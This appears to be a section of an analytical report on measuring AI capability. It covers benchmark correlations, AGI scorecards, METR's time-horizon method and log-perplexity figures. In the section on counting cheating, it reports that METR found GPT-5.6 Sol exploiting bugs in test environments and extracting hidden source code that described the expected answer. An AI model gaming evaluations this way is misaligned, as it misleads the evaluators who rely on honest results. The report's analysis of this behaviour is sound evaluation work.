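*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied this method to the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available. Eight benchmarks had enough shared results to compare, and all 28 pairs of them were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the paper's core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these scores, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of mental tests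 in people.

He then split the models by release date, leaving out the science benchmark so that he could include more of them:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

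Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 all the laboratories were training larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. The laboratories later began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length or to write code.

The 64% figure should carry almost no weight. As Krakauer acknowledges, four models are too few for a significance test on four benchmarks. He ran such a test on the seven models from mid-2024, shuffling their scores to remove any relationship between the benchmarks. In one shuffle out of twenty, the first component still explained 64% or more of the variance, and with only four models, chance would produce a result that high more often.

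The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is also uncertain. A single correlation of 0.90 across eight models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98, which includes the later average of 0.73. Saturation could explain part of the fall too, since the average score on the five core benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between these two periods. When most models are close to the maximum, more of the remaining difference between their scores is noise, so correlations fall even if the abilities are as closely linked as before.

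Krakauer also subtracted the main component from the scores on the five core benchmarks and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, which he interprets as evidence of trade-offs, such as between knowledge and programming. But much of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. The five tests have almost equal weights in the main component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders then add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

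Scores in competition mathematics were still positively correlated with scores in graduate science, as were scores in school arithmetic with scores in programming. This suggests a small but real difference between models that are good at hard reasoning and models that are good at routine procedures.

### Growth that all tests share

Test scores can also correlate just because developers improve their models at everything over time. Suppose there are twelve models, four from each of three years. The first year's models average 30% in both programming and translation, the second year's 50% and the third year's 70%. Within each year, one model is 5 points above average on both tests, one is 5 points below on both, and the other two are each above average on one test and below on the other.

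Within any one year, the models' programming and translation scores have zero correlation, and the first component explains 50% of the variance, the least possible with two tests. If an analyst pools all twelve models, the correlation is 0.91 and the first component explains 96%. These figures are higher because the analyst is comparing old models with new ones, although the two abilities are still unrelated among models from the same year.

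Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which falls only to 0.68 for benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. These correlations are weaker evidence of generality than they appear because, as it also points out, models released years apart score differently on almost any task.

Krakauer tried to remove the shared growth by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. On the five core benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. This roughly agrees with an earlier study he cites, in which Ilić and Gignac found 66% across 591 models. So, at least on these tests, models that outperform their contemporaries on one benchmark tend to do so on the others. But a straight line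 may not remove all the shared growth, since benchmark scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

### One ability or many that improve together

Even a perfect correction for release date would not explain why benchmark scores are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because their customers want them all. A rich developer's models would then be ahead in most fields, as they would in the deep world.

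Epoch AI analysed the scores behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight results. It estimated missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data, which probably makes the scores look more orderly than they are. The first component explained about half the variance, much less than Krakauer's 90%, but for a larger and more varied set of benchmarks.

The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and negative weights to video questions, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

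Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. If later versions of Claude became strong at mathematics, that would fit either world, because outsiders don't know how much Anthropic trains Claude specifically on the subject.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data are secret. The Witness games are close to such a test. The new models did improve on them, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3, and this fits the contingent world somewhat better. In that world, progress can stay broad as long as developers keep paying for it in every field, but an ability that nobody pays for may hardly improve.

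None of these analyses can detect a weakness that all models share. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance, so the test adds nothing to any component. Finding such weaknesses requires comparing models with people.

### Four scales with people on them

The outside project that replaces the ECI with four scores also places people on its scales, from the average person to committees of experts. A single scale works badly for this. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The project's results are from the end of August 2026, just before OpenAI released Astra:

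| Scale | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, freelance projects | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Unknown, because recent models have not taken these tests |

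On this scale, every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups in science, mainly because the tests reward recall across a whole field. This makes the lead less impressive than it looks. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts in the subject scored 43%, but few people would conclude that the model is the better chemist.

The four-scale version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single number does, which is good evidence that one number is not enough when the table includes people. The positions on the scales are less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so a stable answer required extra assumptions. One is that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the last, which builds in some of the progress the scales are supposed to measure. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently,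 and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

### The ten-domain scorecard

A scorecard can start from a list of human abilities instead of whatever benchmarks exist. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of the 33 authors. They took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results, and they gave each of ten domains 10 points:

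| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
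| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

The improvement was broad, covering seven of the ten domains. The scorecard also divides the domains into 47 narrower abilities, and the number scored at zero fell from 32 to 18. But 12 of the 30 points gained came from working with images and sound, which the scored version of GPT-4 could not do at all. The other 18 points came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge.

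Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something and remember it later. The questions test whether a model can, for example, recall yesterday's conversation or apply a formatting rule that a user explained earlier in the week. Neither model could do this to any appreciable degree. In the retrieval domain, both produced ideas fluently but got no points for avoiding invented facts.

Developers can work around a model's missing memory by giving it a very long input containing everything that has happened so far, or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality, because putting everything in the input becomes expensive and doesn't scale to work that lasts for weeks. A user may not care how a system remembers, as long as it does. If the workaround fails on longer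 jobs, a tester should be able to show this by asking the system about something from three weeks ago, whatever mechanism it uses.

The scores are less precise than they look. The scorecard describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so people grade models by hand and may disagree. Most of the narrower abilities are worth only one to four points, which can hide partial progress. *a bad definition of agi* also objects that GPT-5 clearly lacks something most people have, though it is hard to say what. This objection is difficult to test, but the scorecard could miss a weakness that isn't on its list.

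In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores can't show whether the models of 2026 have improved much in the weak domains.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the tasks to a sample of people, so what a "well-educated adult" could do remained a matter of judgement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a way to fix this. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is knowing how far to trust one's own thinking. The other two of its ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

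Testers would give a system private tasks for each ability, checked by an independent party. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's score for each ability would be the percentage of those people it beats. These scores would not be combined into a total, so a system might be reported at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in learning.

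This is still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The study of news ratings found models weak at metacognition, since they gave confident verdicts on thin evidence. If existing benchmarks mostly skip the faculties in which models are worst, an index that combines those benchmarks will overstate how broad the models' abilities are.

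They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what users get and outsiders often can't separate the parts. A system that keeps good notes could therefore do well on memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a contortion. The drawback is that a tool can replace the ability under test. For example, a system that looks up a historical date online has shown that it can search, but not that it remembers the date.

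### An average or the weakest domain

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with a total of 90% but nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. How much this should lower its score depends on how one combines the domains. Compare an even model that gets 63% in every domain with an uneven one that gets 70% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage:

| Model | Nine other domains | Memory storage | Average | Weakest domain |
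|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Uneven | 70% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Uneven, better at the other nine | 80% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Uneven, with some memory | 70% | 30% | 66% | 30% |

The even and uneven models have the same average score, and improving the uneven model's nine strong domains would raise its average more than giving it a memory. Scoring by the weakest domain gives the uneven model a zero until it can remember something. Each rule suits a different job. The uneven model is probably better for one-off legal questions, but the even model is better if a manager explains a procedure on Monday and expects the assistant to follow it on Thursday.

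Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average is too generous, because it lets strength in one domain make up for having none of another. He finds the weakest-domain rule impractical too, since the score changes only when the weakest domain does. His compromise uses a family of averages:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values penalise unevenness more. At minus infinity, only the weakest domain counts. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, his figure for the ordinary average, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

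Much of that fall depends on how Fourati treats zeros. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would make the whole result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and gets 16% for GPT-5. Replacing them with 1% would have given about 39%, and no realistic test of memory could distinguish a score of 1% from that tiny number. He supports the 24% figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5 has since reached 90.4% on that test, so a low score there was probably a poor guide to how balanced a model's abilities are overall.

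The result of the weakest-domain rule also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities, because almost any system or person will score zero on something if the list is long enough. GPT-5 scores zero in one of the ten domains but in 18 of the 47 narrower abilities, and seven of those 18 are kinds of speed.

#### How people would do under the strict rule

Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. How strict this standard is depends on what counts as lagging. One of their example profiles describes a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do the same. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, roughly what psychologists find for mental tests, about one in eleven would.

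About ten out of eleven people would fail a test that requires a score above the median in every faculty. This supports the complaint by Chen and colleagues that sceptics ask more of machines than of people. A fairer version of the strict rule would lower the minimum for each faculty to a level that nearly all healthy adults reach. GPT-5 would still have failed on memory storage, since nearly everyone can remember something from yesterday.

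#### Which rule each side uses

Enthusiasts mostly judge AI by its overall performance across tasks. Chen and colleagues add up evidence from many kinds of task, and the standard in OpenAI's Charter is "most" economically valuable work, so a system can fail at some jobs and still meet it. Critics mostly judge AI by its weakest domain. Walsh's offer to eat his hat was about trivial things that an eight-year-old can do, so a model's success at mathematics has no bearing on it.

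The scorecard uses both rules. It reports progress as an average, but a model reaches AGI only at 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the definition, however high their average. People who aren't sceptics use the strict rule too. Brockman's claim in the spring of 2026 was about an AGI's weakest abilities. To support it, OpenAI would need to publish Astra's lowest scores next to ordinary people's scores on the same tasks.

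## Measuring the length of tasks a model can finish

Testers can also compare models with people by how long a person would need to do the work a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people share the chart of these horizons so widely that many call it "the METR graph". This may be because two hours is easier to picture than an ECI of 150.

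In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explains that it chose task length as its measure because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. METR also found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each.

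### From human times to a horizon

METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person took one hour and another took four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

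The model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve it fits to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with human time in place of estimated difficulty, so h is measured in hours.

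Suppose two models each attempt five tasks eight times:

| Human time | Successes, older model | Successes, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 8 |
| 16 minutes | 6 | 8 |
| 64 minutes | 4 | 8 |
| 4.3 hours | 2 | 7 |
| 17 hours | 0 | 6 |

A program finds the values of h and β that make these results most probable. The older model's successes and failures are symmetrical around the 64-minute task, so its h is 64 minutes. Its β is about 1.15. The horizon for any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, that is 64 × (1/4)^(1/1.15), or about 19 minutes.

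The newer model's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, although the longest task takes 17 hours. The fitted curve crosses 50% at a length for which there are no tasks, so its shape there is a guess. If the model had failed one more of its eight attempts at the 17-hour task, its 50% horizon would have been about 23 hours. The same failure would have lowered the 80% horizon less, from about 12 hours to 8.5, because that horizon lies within the range of the tasks.

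METR estimates the uncertainty in the horizon by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve each time. The resulting interval shows how much the horizon might change with a different selection of similar tasks.

### From GPT-4 to the November 2026 update

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated new horizons for 14 models. The first five rows below come from that edition:

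| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
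| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

METR summarises such a series by its doubling time, which depends heavily on where the series starts. Since 2019, the best horizon has doubled every 196 days. The doubling time is 131 days (with an interval from 107 to 161) if the series starts in 2023, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. At these three rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 a year.

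METR updated the chart again on 20 November with new results for public models, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days), which is between METR's figures for series that start in 2023 and 2024.

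METR tested Astra on a new set that includes much longer tasks, and changing the tasks can change a horizon a lot. Comparing Astra's horizon of a working week, say 40 hours, with Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February therefore doesn't establish that the horizon more than tripled in seven months.

### How the choice of tasks and curve changes the result

The January edition shows how much the estimated horizon depends on the tasks. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6, though neither model had changed. The horizon grew 26-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the old task set and 61-fold on the new one. METR also switched testing software, but it attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

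METR then found a mistake in its calculation and corrected it on 3 March 2026. The program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier language models. It therefore slightly reduced the measured growth.

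Mistakes on easy tasks can flatten the curve in the same way. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. A few failures on very short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which pushed the 50% point further out. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, as expected for a more reliable model.

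METR tried other reasonable choices for Opus 4.6 too:

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours |

About 15% of the tasks are public, and most models have similar horizons with or without them. Opus 4.6 did much better on the public tasks, almost entirely because of four machine-learning tasks on which it far outperformed its predecessor. This could suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects instead that the model is good at optimisation problems. If so, a handful of tasks out of 228 added almost five hours to its horizon.

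### The longest tasks

The January set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours and none longer than 30 hours. In February METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated". When it added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A measurement above 16 hours shows that a model is very capable, but not whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60.

The shortage of long tasks was partly deliberate. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors says that the time horizon is easy to interpret but uses data inefficiently, and that they made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was enough when the best models had horizons of an hour or two. METR has to add longer tasks as models improve, and each new 40-hour task requires either finding someone to spend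 a week on it or estimating how long it would take a person.

### Whether to count cheating

Because there are few long tasks, how METR scores a few suspicious successes can also decide the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

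| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Compared with Opus 4.6 four months earlier, Sol was slightly worse, six times better or more than 22 times better, depending on which of the three figures is used. METR does not consider any of them robust.

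The tester wants to know whether Sol could have finished these tasks honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that it never could, and counting every one as a success assumes that it always could. Leaving these attempts out avoids both assumptions, but Sol cheated so often that this left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give a better answer. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help too.

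METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research tasks. It based this on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge Sol, but the judgement can't serve as further evidence for the trend because it already relies partly on it.

### Success half the time

The most common complaint about the 50% horizon is that the bar is too low, because an employer wouldn't keep an assistant who failed at half of the work. The 80% horizon is much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes on the original set of tasks, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR's formula would then put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could ruin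 the result.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice between them affects estimates of how capable a model is but not much how fast models improve. That is a good answer for questions about growth. The 80% horizon is also further below the length of the longest tasks in the set. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview, well within the range that METR's tasks covered. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive to the choice of curve. Other reasonable curves would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by at most 35%.

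A 50% success rate can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks GPT-5 can do may therefore get much more out of it than they would expect from the 50% figure.

### Software tasks that a program can grade

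The tasks behind the chart are mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, though many of these results rest on weaker data. Across all economically valuable work, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could have a horizon of ten hours in programming and a few minutes in some other job, so a headline that gives a single figure in hours should say that the figure is for software.

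METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. The instructions are complete, nobody has to consult a colleague, and a program can check the result. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In a later study, their performance dropped substantially when the grading covered all of the work rather than only what an automatic test could check. METR accepts this objection and says that an eight-hour horizon therefore would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

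The November update includes some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing useful evaluations is part of METR's job, and the models that failed at it include some that can do a week of programming. On real work inside AI companies, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 9 and 16 minutes.

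### How long people really take

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and relied on estimates for the other 26. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three. The largest of many noisy estimates are likely to be too large, so most of the longest tasks probably take less time than METR assumes. METR's rough adjustment for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

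Another error has the opposite effect, making horizons too short. METR calculates human times only from people who finished, and those who failed would probably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. For Opus 4.6, the two corrections might roughly cancel.

Neither correction addresses whose working time should define a task's length. METR's professionals are new to each task, and someone who already knows the project could be much faster. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire.

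Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizons. If every task took people twice as long as estimated, every model's horizon would double, but the ratios between horizons, and so the doubling time, would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

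An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and models would seem to improve more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

### What the horizon can show over six months and two years

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about threefold in six months and a hundredfold in two years. METR's intervals for recent models often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate. That uncertainty is small compared with two years of growth but about as large as six months of it. A main author of the original paper wrote in January that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

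Over two years, the horizon shows beyond reasonable doubt that models became able to do much longer software tasks. It grew about 35-fold in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3, and the bottom of o3's interval is more than ten times the top of GPT-4's. The increase is also large under the less favourable calculations. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, with an interval from 3 to 10. Opus 4.6 came out 21 months later, and the lowest of its four figures, 5.3 hours, is about 30 times the top of GPT-4o's interval.

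The evidence is weaker over shorter periods. The horizon grew 2.6-fold in the roughly seven months between o3 and Opus 4.5. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that growth runs from about 1.1-fold to 6.4-fold. Opus 4.5 is probably better, but the doubling time could be anywhere from under three months to several years. The true interval is narrower because both models attempted many of the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison, as Miller recommends, would show how much narrower.

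A six-month comparison also depends on which models METR has tested, since it does not test every release. During the summer of 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without horizons. If METR skips the best model at the start of a period, the growth will look too large. To measure the next six months, METR would need to run the best models from both ends of the period on the longer November task set, with the same rule for cheating.

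## Measuring how well a model predicts text

Time horizons and benchmarks need harder tasks as models improve. Measuring how well a model predicts text mostly avoids this problem. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. A tester can then show the model text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next.

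The standard summary of these probabilities is *log-perplexity*, which developers also call pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. Suppose the model gives the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have an average of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

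Log-perplexity can't saturate in the way a test does, because a model that already gives the correct token a probability of 80% can still raise it to 90%. But it can't reach zero on real text, because some tokens are unpredictable. If a programmer is equally likely to name a variable "total" or "sum", even the best possible model can give each name only 50%, which contributes 0.69 for that token. Nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach on real text.

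### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models back to GPT-3.5, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers usually keep such figures secret. OpenAI measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it held out of training, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits for log-perplexity and other measures, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not suggest a first limit or a date.

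Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He published Anthropic's own series and compared both companies' figures with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table combines OpenAI's figures with those in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange:

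| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to judge how large a fall in log-perplexity is. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by 0.03 from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model. If the floor were 0.6, the recent fall would have removed 18% of the avoidable error, almost as much as the 21% removed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the floor were 0.3, the recent fall would have removed 6% and the earlier one 12%. Pachocki expects smaller falls to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, but nobody can check how close they are.

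### Whether new abilities follow a lower figure

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that later techniques such as prompting and reinforcement learning (training through rewards for successful attempts) draw them out. Better prediction should require more ability. For example, if a text contains "7 × 4 + 8 × 8 =", a model that can do the sum can give 92 a higher probability than a model that can't.

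Pachocki also points to what each model could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning steps, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. Models below 0.8 showed new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and he says the groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model at about 0.76.

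All of these links were drawn after the fact. Pachocki concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, went further, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. Mathematics is the best example because OpenAI had been asking similar questions all along. But the newer model presumably had better post-training too, so its lower log-perplexity may be only part of the explanation.

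The link between loss and general strength is better supported. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Nobody has shown that it can forecast a particular ability. Pachocki forecasts that "further transformative capabilities" will appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be, so almost any impressive result would fit. The forecast would be a much better test if he named an ability that models at 0.73 lack and models at 0.69 should have.

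### Almost three years with little change

Mowshowitz points out that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, in December 2025. The ECI rose by about 28 points over the same period, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Someone who followed only log-perplexity would have thought OpenAI's models were hardly improving.

Most of the gain came after pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. Log-perplexity can't reflect the reasoning that o1 and o3 do before answering, because the pretrained model has to predict each token without working through the problem first. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so a limit on log-perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable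 o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also rose on the index, from 130 to 140.5, while their loss stayed at 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale.

The flat stretch doesn't show that pretraining stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in scaling pretraining to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. It cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5.

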